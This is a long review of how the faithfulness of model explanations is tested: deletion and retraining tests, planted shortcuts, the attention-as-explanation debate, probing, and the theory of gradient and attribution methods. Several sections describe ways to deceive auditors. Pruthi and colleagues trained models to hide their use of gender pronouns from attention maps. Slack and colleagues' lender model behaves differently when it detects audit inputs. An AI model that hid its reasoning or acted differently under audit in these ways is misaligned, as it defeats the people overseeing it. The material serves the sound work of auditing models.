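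Researchers have also shown that a search algorithm can look directly for the words that score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If these scores were the same as faithfulness, we could just run the search and would have little need for gradients, attention or any other method. The search also does reasonably well on several other measures, so the scores aren't meaningless. But when a gradient method does badly on a deletion test, we know only that gradients and deletions disagree, not which of them is wrong.

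#### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove and retrain* (ROAR) to deal with the strange inputs. It has three steps:

1. Use an explanation method to find the most important features of every training and test image.
2. Remove those features from both sets.
3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence that the method is more faithful. The new model has trained on images with missing parts, so such images are no longer unlike its training data.

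The image classifiers were still fairly accurate after 90% of the features had been removed. Much of the drop in earlier deletion tests may therefore have come from unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of important features.

The objection to ROAR is that retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different words. Suppose "great" and "love" always appear together in the training reviews, and the original model uses only "great". If we delete "great" everywhere and retrain, the new model can learn to use "love" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then wrongly count "great" as unimportant to the original model. The procedure seems better suited to finding what information a dataset contains than to explaining a model already in use.

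### Comparison with random explanations

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and compares each explanation with random selections of words. Removing most of a text nearly always affects the prediction, so an explanation's raw score means little without the scores of random selections for comparison.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the explanation's words preserve more of the signal than 46 of these sets, its *win rate* is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

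Basu and Chakraborty run the test both by deleting the remaining words and by *retrieval infill*, which replaces them with words from other texts after filtering out words that suggest a label. In the example, infill lowers the preserved signal to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

They tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models and four English tasks, always keeping the top 20% of tokens. These are some of the win rates for attention:

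| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, natural language inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, natural language inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |

For Llama 3.2 on inference, attention does slightly better than gradients under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%) but far worse under infill (42.6% against 83.4%). A researcher who used only one procedure could easily recommend the wrong method. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly advise reporting both results and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

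In 18 of the 56 English settings that used deletion, the win rate was below 50%, so the explanations did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients. However, 16 of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, and half were within five points of 50%. For one win rate of 34.2%, the paper reports a confidence interval of 28.7% to 39.7%, so gaps of a few points could easily be noise. A safer conclusion is that these explanations were often no better than chance.

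Some individual cases are clearer. In reviews with words like "gorgeous" and "witty", the gradients for one model ranked "a" as the most important word and didn't highlight the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty examined four such examples, and in each the explanation beat none of the random sets under either procedure. This gives some reason to blame the explanation rather than the model, although an explanation that looks silly can still be faithful.

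Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether win rates correlated with human agreement, measured by the overlap between the top tokens and the words people had marked as relevant. For three models on natural language inference, the correlations were all below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship, and this was only one dataset, but the result supports keeping human approval out of the test. In one comparison, Sun found that explanations made of linked pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but that there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights.

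The random baseline often changes the verdict. In a separate experiment on models' written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their win rates with raw comprehensiveness scores, using a cut-off for each. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. In one setting, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. ICE is still a deletion test, so the circularity objection applies to it as well.

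### Planted answers

When researchers can't find out what a model's predictions depend on, they can try to control it. They can explain a model simple enough to read, as Ribeiro and colleagues did to test LIME, or plant a shortcut in the training data that a larger model has to use.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the design with an example in which researchers first give every review a random label, so that nothing in the text predicts it. The researchers then change every grammatical article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in the others. A model that gets the labels right must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation of its predictions has to highlight them, even if that looks implausible.

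Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real data and added 20% more examples that contained invented tokens. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token gives away the label.
- A token gives away the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put one of the tokens into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that the token would be familiar to the model but would not predict the label by itself.

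They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. When every test example contained a shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. So the planted tokens were necessary for the task, and the models used them.

Finally, Bastings and colleagues measured the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top. The table averages their results over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and BERT is a transformer.

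| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this. Small choices also mattered, since no result for BERT was above 0.46 when they averaged the numbers in each token's gradient instead of taking its length. Success on an easy shortcut didn't carry over to harder ones. For the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient × input found the token every time when the shortcut was a single token, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut needed a second one.

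These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because the faithfulness of gradients differed from network to network. However, each model was trained only once, and the shortcuts tested were ones that a highlighted word can reveal. A method that finds a planted token may do worse when the evidence is spread over a whole review.

Tests with planted answers and deletion tests can rank methods differently. In a deletion test with BERT on short movie reviews, Basu and Chakraborty found that LIME's top words preserved the most signal of four methods (0.62) and the gradient's the least (0.39). On the same dataset, Bastings and colleagues found the gradient's length better than LIME at finding all three kinds of planted shortcut. LIME works by hiding words, so a test that removes words may favour it. But that can't be the whole reason, because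 the gradient scored higher than LIME in the deletion test on long reviews (0.52 to 0.18).

### Which tests to use, and which families have had them

Lyu and colleagues recommend three kinds of test:

- checks against axioms that they consider reasonable, such as that an explanation should change when the model's weights are randomised
- prediction from the explanation, with a fixed rule or a second model as the observer
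- models or tasks with known answers

They advise using more than one test, because many of these tests check only a necessary condition. Failing one is evidence against a method, but a method that passes may still be unfaithful on ordinary inputs. They don't recommend stability, because it rests on a doubtful assumption, or human ratings, because they measure plausibility. They also leave out deletion tests, because of their circularity and because nobody has fully solved the problem of strange inputs in text. I agree with this ranking, although of the tests here, only planted answers give the researcher good grounds for knowing what the model used.

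Chan, Kong and Guanqing (2022) tested the faithfulness measures themselves by checking whether different measures could distinguish random explanations from relatively faithful ones. But this test requires deciding in advance which explanations are relatively faithful, and a reliable way to do that would make the measures unnecessary.

Counterfactual methods have been tested the most explicitly, usually with prediction tests or against known answers, as with Anchors, LIME and DiffMask. Most backpropagation-based methods were published without any empirical test of faithfulness. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are exceptions, but their tests removed pixels or words, so their good results depend on a standard taken from counterfactual methods.

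Similarity-based methods have probably received the least faithfulness testing, apart from checks like Hanawa and colleagues' random-weights test. Self-explanatory models also need testing, even though their explanations are built in.

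## Whether what is active inside a model is what it used

If a late layer gives "great" an attention weight of 0.4, that weight was part of the computation. Researchers dispute whether this shows that the model answered "positive" because of "great". That is a causal claim, so an observed weight or activation supports it only if changing that value would change the output. Researchers also disagree about whether a fair test can use any change made by hand or only changes that a trained model could have produced.

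### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly studied LSTMs with a single attention layer, on tasks such as sentiment classification and diagnosis from hospital records.

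They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient to test whether the two agreed. On short film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.4, so roughly 70% of word pairs were in the same order in both rankings. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that doesn't mix words together before the attention layer, the correlations were about 0.69 for the reviews and 0.65 for the posts.

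To test the effect of different attention weights, Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights in trained models and left the vectors being averaged unchanged. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a high weight. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. For this review, they found a set that highlighted words like "was" instead. Across their datasets, the weights they found were often almost as different from the originals as possible. Texts that the model labelled as showing diabetes were an exception, because changing the attention did change those predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

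An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can matter so little. Suppose attention averages three vectors, for "great", "movie" and "is", and each vector adds a number to the score for "positive". If each vector contains information only about its own word, these numbers might be 4, 0 and 0. Changing the weights from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then lowers the score from 3.2 to 0.4. But an LSTM passes information about "great" to the other vectors, so the numbers might instead be 2, 1.9 and 2.1. The same change in weights then moves the score only from 2.00 to 2.07. The score is still high because of "great", even though the weight at its position has little effect.

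### Weights that a model could have learned

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that this experiment had produced different weights but not a model that would compute them. The search also had few constraints, because it treated each review separately. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so there were about 179 weights to adjust for a single output.

They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so another explanation doesn't refute it. This holds for min(1, x1 + x2), where "great" alone and "love" alone are both correct answers. But it doesn't justify a heat map that highlights "was", because the word itself isn't enough for the prediction, even though the vector at that position may be.

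Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, one of which replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. This barely affected performance on two news datasets. On one of them, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, went from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that these datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything, because the models don't need it. On the diabetes task, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

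Another test measures how much attention normally varies when the same network is trained from eight random starting points. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot on records without diabetes, so the altered weights there are less surprising.

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a whole model that had to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible on every text. The results are more mixed than Lyu and colleagues suggest when they say that such training seldom reached the adversarial weights. On long film reviews, one adversary reached an average difference of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate on most of their datasets, but argue that the search on individual reviews greatly exaggerated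 how easy it is.

The last test gives fixed attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
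| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But they can be useful to another model without having caused the first model's prediction. The adversary on long reviews is also a trained model, with nearly the same accuracy as the original but a very different heat map, so good predictions don't guarantee informative attention.

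### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from chosen words. They added a penalty to the training objective:

−λ log(1 − attention on the forbidden words)

If the forbidden words receive 90% of the attention, the penalty is 2.3λ. If they receive 1%, it is 0.01λ.

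In one task, the correct label depended only on the gender pronouns in a biography. An ordinary LSTM gave those pronouns 96.8% of its attention and was 100% accurate. After training with the penalty, the model gave them practically none and was still 100% accurate. A model trained on the same biographies with the pronouns removed reached only 63.3%, so the penalised model must have been using them.

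Pruthi and colleagues also found out how the models kept using the pronouns while giving them little attention. When the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero, the LSTM still got over 99% of cases right, because its earlier steps had copied the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model, which couldn't copy information this way, had made the pronouns' vectors longer to compensate for their small weights, so its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were zero.

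They then showed people the attention of models that relied partly on gender to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. With ordinary attention, the participants thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the models' accuracy was about the same. There were only three participants, but the accuracy results don't depend on them.

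Hiding attention sometimes lowered accuracy. On film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. The experiment still shows that a low attention weight is poor evidence that a model ignored a word, especially when an auditor doesn't know how the developer trained the model. It doesn't establish that ordinary training produces deceptive weights.

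### Translation and the case for other methods

Defenders of attention argue that classifying a single text is the wrong test because the attention layer often has little effect in that task. In a translation model, an encoder processes the source sentence, a decoder generates the translation, and attention connects the two. Lyu and colleagues cite studies from 2019 in which changing this encoder-decoder attention substantially altered the translations, while attention heads within the encoder or decoder had less effect.

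Pruthi and colleagues found something similar in English-to-German translation. With learned attention, the model scored 24.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 18.5 with equal weights and 14.9 with no attention. But when they cut the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, the model still scored 23.7. So the translation model needs attention, but a particular weight may still mislead about which word the model used.

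Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, concluded that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use gradients, relevance propagation or deletion rather than attention weights. These methods measure an input word's effect on the output, while an attention weight describes one point between the two. They also need so little computation that attention's convenience is not a good reason to prefer it. Even in translation, a 2019 study they cite found that such methods matched source and target words better than attention did.

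I agree with Bastings and Filippova's verdict for that purpose, but not every alternative is faithful. Gradient × input, for example, found fewer than half of the planted words in BERT. They also accept that attention is worth studying for other reasons, such as finding out what different heads do.

Grimsley and colleagues raised a more radical objection in 2020. They argued that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network the same. But an intervention only has to hold fixed what the attention weights don't affect, and Jain and Wallace did that when they kept the vectors that attention averages unchanged.

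### Why attention misleads, and attempts to repair it

Lyu and colleagues identify three possible causes of unfaithful attention, one of which is that earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. Tutek and Snajder (2020) changed training to keep each position's vector close to its original word, or to make the word recoverable from the vector. Changing the attention then had a larger effect on predictions. This training method makes attention more informative in the new model, but it can't explain a model already trained without it.

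Another cause is that researchers often look at only one layer. Attention rollout and attention flow instead follow the attention weights through every layer. In 2021, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flow gives Shapley values under certain conditions. However, these values divide up attention, and the same division may not hold for the model's output.

An explanation can present evidence against a label as support for it, and following more layers doesn't solve this problem. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) exposes it with a test that removes or masks the feature with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score implies. Suppose attention gives its highest weight to "bonehead" in a positive review. If removing the word raises confidence in "positive",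 the explanation has failed, because the word was evidence against that label.

Raw attention did worst in this test, and Lyu and colleagues report that rollout did almost as badly. Attention weights are never negative, so neither method can show that a word counts against the prediction. Another repair multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. This method would expose the trick with longer vectors, but it also did badly in this test because lengths are never negative either.

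The third cause is that attention is not designed to make a weight measure its effect on the output. The usual fix is to combine the weight with its gradient. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) edited the weights of trained classifiers and found that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect better than rankings by weight size. Liu and colleagues also found far fewer errors of direction when they multiplied attention by its gradient. But the added information about the output comes from backpropagation, so these results hardly support reading attention alone.

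The same is true of a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation and checks it by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights. The check is sensible, but the causal evidence comes from removing the sentences, not from the weights.

### What a probe can read

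A *probing classifier*, or probe, is a small model that predicts a property from another model's representations. To find out whether a network encodes tense, a researcher freezes its weights, runs sentences through it and saves the vector it produces for each one. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each sentence's tense from its vector. If the probe predicts tense well on new sentences, the vectors encode tense.

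A powerful probe might learn the property itself instead of reading it from the vector. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes one safeguard, *selectivity*, which is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version. For example, if a probe scores 90% on real grammatical labels and 70% on arbitrary ones, its selectivity is 20 points. Selectivity helps establish that the vector encodes the property, but not that the model uses it.

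In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help distinguish one label from another. They compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

For one type of LSTM, a probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in the restricted network and 82.9% in the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained by other researchers. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 61.4%, still above chance. A network can therefore keep information just because it was in the input.

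In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared how well a probe could read a property with how removing that property affected BERT's word predictions. They removed properties from BERT's last layer by projection and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% when it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
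|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe predicted phrase boundaries well, but removing this information didn't reduce accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Parts of speech clearly mattered, because removing information about them reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions did.

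The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. Removing information about them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the word to predict was masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.67% in both cases.

Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property. But they tested only six properties, and raw accuracy is a poor comparison when guessing is right 11% of the time for one property and 86% for another. If we use the probe's improvement over guessing instead, their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.77. How easily a probe can read a property may therefore be a rough guide to whether the model uses it, though the phrase boundaries show that it isn't a reliable one.

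### Switching learned features off and on

The same question applies to the directions that sparse autoencoders find. Researchers can switch a feature off by subtracting its direction from the activations, or amplify it by adding more. Switching it off tests whether the prediction needed the feature, while amplifying it tests what the model would do with more of it, which may be irrelevant to the original prediction. For example, adding a large amount of the "legal text" direction to the film review's activations might change the label even though that feature was at zero before.

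Switching off a feature can also change the prediction when the feature's label is wrong. In the layer with two neurons where "praise" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), an autoencoder might describe 5 units of praise, (3, 4), as 3 units of "legal text" and 4 of "DNA". If a researcher switches off "legal text", the values become (0, 4) and the amount of praise falls from 5 to 3.2. The prediction may change, although the review contains nothing about law, because the "legal text" direction overlaps with the praise direction, which the model does use.

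This may be why Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on targeted edits. Their comparison serves as a control, as removing random directions from BERT does. A successful edit is good evidence for a particular feature only if it works better than the control.

Swapping word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a test of this kind, because it had more effect than swapping the much larger remainder of the representation. But swapping "Spanish" for "French" had an effect in some tasks and not in others, so a causal result for one task may not apply to another.

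Failing to amplify a feature is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. When some of Steerling-8B's concepts didn't respond to steering, Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the model not having been trained with steering.

### What would settle a claim

Suppose someone claims that a model classified the film review as positive partly because its vector for "love" encodes that the word is a verb. To test this, a researcher could remove that information, or replace it with a value the model produces on real reviews, and measure how much the label's probability changes. Removing the same number of random directions should change it less. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues give the property back to the model and retrain the layers above. If performance doesn't recover, the edit probably destroyed something else as well.

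Even a clear result would apply only to that layer and that kind of input. If nothing changes, the model may have used the information earlier or have a second copy elsewhere.

Observation alone can still show that a model didn't use something. If an attention weight is exactly zero, nothing passes from that position through that head on that input. If no sufficiently powerful probe can read a property from a layer, later layers that depend only on that layer can't be using it. A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence, because the property may be encoded nonlinearly.

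Comparing a model's successes with its failures can also provide evidence against an explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined whether language models disobey an instruction not to use a word because they attend to the instruction differently. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These results are evidence against a general difference in attention, although averages over heads and layers could hide a difference in just a few of them.

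## Whether gradients or deletions give the right feature scores

To show that a model used a word, a researcher has to connect that word with the output. Gradients and deletions both do this, but they often give the same word different scores. With min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 stands for "great" and x2 for "love", each word in the film review scores 0 by its gradient, 0.5 by integrated gradients or Shapley values, and 0 by leave-one-out. All of these numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

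- The gradient gives the local slope. Would the output change if this word's value changed slightly?
- Integrated gradients and Shapley values give a share of a change. The output is 0 for a review with neither word and 1 for this one, so how much of that rise belongs to this word?
- Leave-one-out gives the effect of removal. Would the output be lower without this word?

Both methods give a score of zero only because the function is saturated. If the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, the gradient is 1 for each word, while removing a word lowers the output by 0.3 or 0.4.

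People who argue about which method is right may therefore disagree about what a contribution is, or only about whether a method measures it properly. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues among the evidence that explanation methods tend to give widely different results. It also cites work from 2024 on how developers can exploit these differences to build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations.

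### Gradient maps that ignore the model

A feature score should depend on the model it describes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for image classifiers. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A method whose maps hardly change in these tests can't show what the model learned.

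| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | Clear change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Similar appearance, but different signs |
| Guided backpropagation, guided GradCAM | Hardly any change |

GradCAM makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer, and guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

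In a photograph of a bird, integrated gradients still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. Someone looking at the picture could easily take it for a sound explanation. The rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only when the scores' signs were included. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

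In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They analysed a network with random weights, in which each filter responds to small patches of the image. Suppose a patch has the values (1, 0) and four filters respond to it. Filters (1, 2) and (1, −2) count towards the label, and filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) count equally strongly against it.

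The ordinary gradient adds the first pair and subtracts the second, which gives (2, 0) − (2, 0) = (0, 0). Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signals, so it returns (2, 0), a scaled copy of the patch. This generalizes beyond these four filters because only filters that respond positively to a patch let a signal through, and on average those filters point in the patch's direction. With enough random filters, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the whole image, whichever label the researcher asks about, while the ordinary gradient gives random noise.

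DeconvNet also produces noise in this simple network, but it behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network includes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. In trained networks, both methods recover only part of the image because the filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges.

Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

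These results are strong evidence against guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, but the plain gradient passed every test. The case against integrated gradients is weaker than it looks from the pictures. Images of handwritten digits have a background of zeros, so any method that multiplies by the input gives the background a score of zero, which makes the map look like the digit even in a random network. But zero is the correct score for a blank pixel in every network if the score measures how much the pixel contributed compared with a blank image.

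The randomization tests also assume that a trained network and a random one should have different explanations, which isn't always true. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of random filters and found that even its plain gradients show edges, because different units switch on at an edge than in the uniform areas around it. Those gradients correctly measure how the network's output changes with its input. If a trained network with the same architecture also responds to edges, similar maps could be accurate for both.

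Passing the tests is also weak evidence. A method that turned the model's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because its output would change when the weights changed. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, not to judge existing methods overall.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, but the scores depend on that baseline. If the baseline is a review that already contains "love" but not "great", the output is 1 along the whole path, and both words get 0 instead of 0.5. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets 0. With an all-black image as the baseline, for example, the black pixels of a black cat get 0, even if the model can't recognise the cat without them.

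The effect on real models can be large. In the experiments with planted words, replacing the all-zero baseline with a mask made integrated gradients much better at finding those words in BERT, but a similar change made the method slightly worse for an LSTM.

Defenders of integrated gradients can reply that a question about contribution always involves a comparison. "Why positive?" might mean "Why positive and not neutral?" or "Why positive and not negative?", and the answers can differ. Anyone using a deletion method also chooses a comparison when deciding what to put in a word's place. The plain gradient needs no baseline, but only because it measures the effect of tiny changes to the input.

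This reply seems right, but it means that a score without its baseline is incomplete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends the point to the whole group of methods that divide an output among its features. It traces their disagreements and failures to five choices:

- how to value the output when some features are missing
- which reference input to use
- which path to follow from the reference to the input
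- which altered inputs to sample
- which rule to use for passing relevance down through the layers

It proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies report choices like these along with their scores.

### Deletions and inputs the model has never seen

Deletion methods measure real changes in the output, but often on texts that nobody would write. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. As Lyu and colleagues describe the attack, one part of the model detects whether an input is genuine or has had features erased, and another part makes the decision.

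Suppose a lender's model decides real loan applications by gender alone, but uses income instead when a detector finds missing fields. An auditor who runs LIME or SHAP on an application feeds the model many copies with random fields hidden, so the model decides those copies by income. The resulting scores indicate that income matters and gender doesn't, even though the model decides every real application by gender.

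The attack shows that these scores describe the model's behaviour on altered inputs, which can differ completely from its behaviour on real ones. It requires a working detector and a developer who wants to deceive. An auditor can counter it fairly simply by changing only the gender on a genuine application. If the result is still realistic, the detector won't flag it and the model's decision will change.

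The attack isn't a reason to prefer gradients, because gradients can be manipulated too. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers gave models entirely different gradients with little effect on the models' predictions. The manipulation worked against plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

Even with a model that isn't designed to mislead, deleting a word can create a strange input that changes the output for reasons unrelated to the missing word. One remedy is to substitute a realistic replacement, though the effect varies a lot. When Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations based on attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved the result across their threshold for a faithful explanation in 5 of 28 comparisons. On short texts, the median gap between the two procedures was 1.7 percentage points and the largest was 44.

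Another remedy is to train the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, fine-tunes a trained model this way before testing its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests what the model would do if it could handle such inputs, not what the deployed model does. Removing features and retraining has the same problem. Masking words in Steerling-8B doesn't, because that model was trained on masked text from the start.

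### Words that stand in for each other

Deletion can give misleading scores even when the inputs are realistic. A review might call a film "mediocre, maybe even bad". As with "great" and "love", either "mediocre" or "bad" may be enough for the label, so leave-one-out may give both a score close to zero.

*Interaction scores* address this by measuring how much the effect of two words together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two words, the usual calculation is

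f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The next table compares three functions that all output 1 for the film review. The first outputs 1 if either word is present, the second adds half a point for each word, and the third outputs 1 only if both are present.

| Function | Shapley value of each word | Effect of deleting one word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
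| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(x1, x2) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Unlike Shapley values, the interaction scores can distinguish these functions. A negative score means the words can replace each other, and a positive score means both words are needed.

Measuring a pair of words in a longer text also requires deciding what to do with the remaining words. Archipelago, a method from 2020, erases them all. According to Lyu and colleagues, it was faithful on synthetic tasks with known answers, but on sentiment classification its developers evaluated only plausibility. Erasing all but two words also produces very strange reviews, so the method addresses one objection but strengthens another.

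Another objection is that deletion can miss a word the model used but could have done without. In De Cao and colleagues' example, a model can find an answer without the rest of the paragraph but may have used the rest when it was there. This problem affects scores as well as tests. For the film review, leave-one-out gives "love" a score of 0 both in the network that adds the two inputs and in the program that stops after finding "great", although only the network used "love".

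How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. An applicant who asks whether a lender would have approved her loan if she were a man wants to know the effect of that change, however the model computed the answer. A developer who wants to know which words the model processed has to change values inside the computation.

### When feature scores are no better than guessing

People often use a score suited to one question to answer another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which researchers used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules for a clinical trial of cancer patients. When a rule's value was close to zero, they concluded that the rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be as unreliable as guesses.

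Their theorem covers methods that satisfy two conditions. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. *Linearity* requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away, as ReLU networks can. Finally, the baseline has to include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-zero baseline usually does.

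The proof constructs models that have the same scores but differ in exactly the respect the user cares about. For a single feature with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outputs x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B: rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
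| C: falls from 5, then matches A near x = 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 | +1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. The same holds for models with many features because, by linearity, each feature's function can bend in the same way without affecting the other features' scores.

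Suppose a user wants to identify models like B, in which increasing the feature lowers the output. *Sensitivity* is the worst-case probability that the user identifies such a model, and *specificity* is the worst-case probability that the user rules out a model like A. By the theorem, the two can't add up to more than 1 if the user has only the score. Flipping a coin already gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each.

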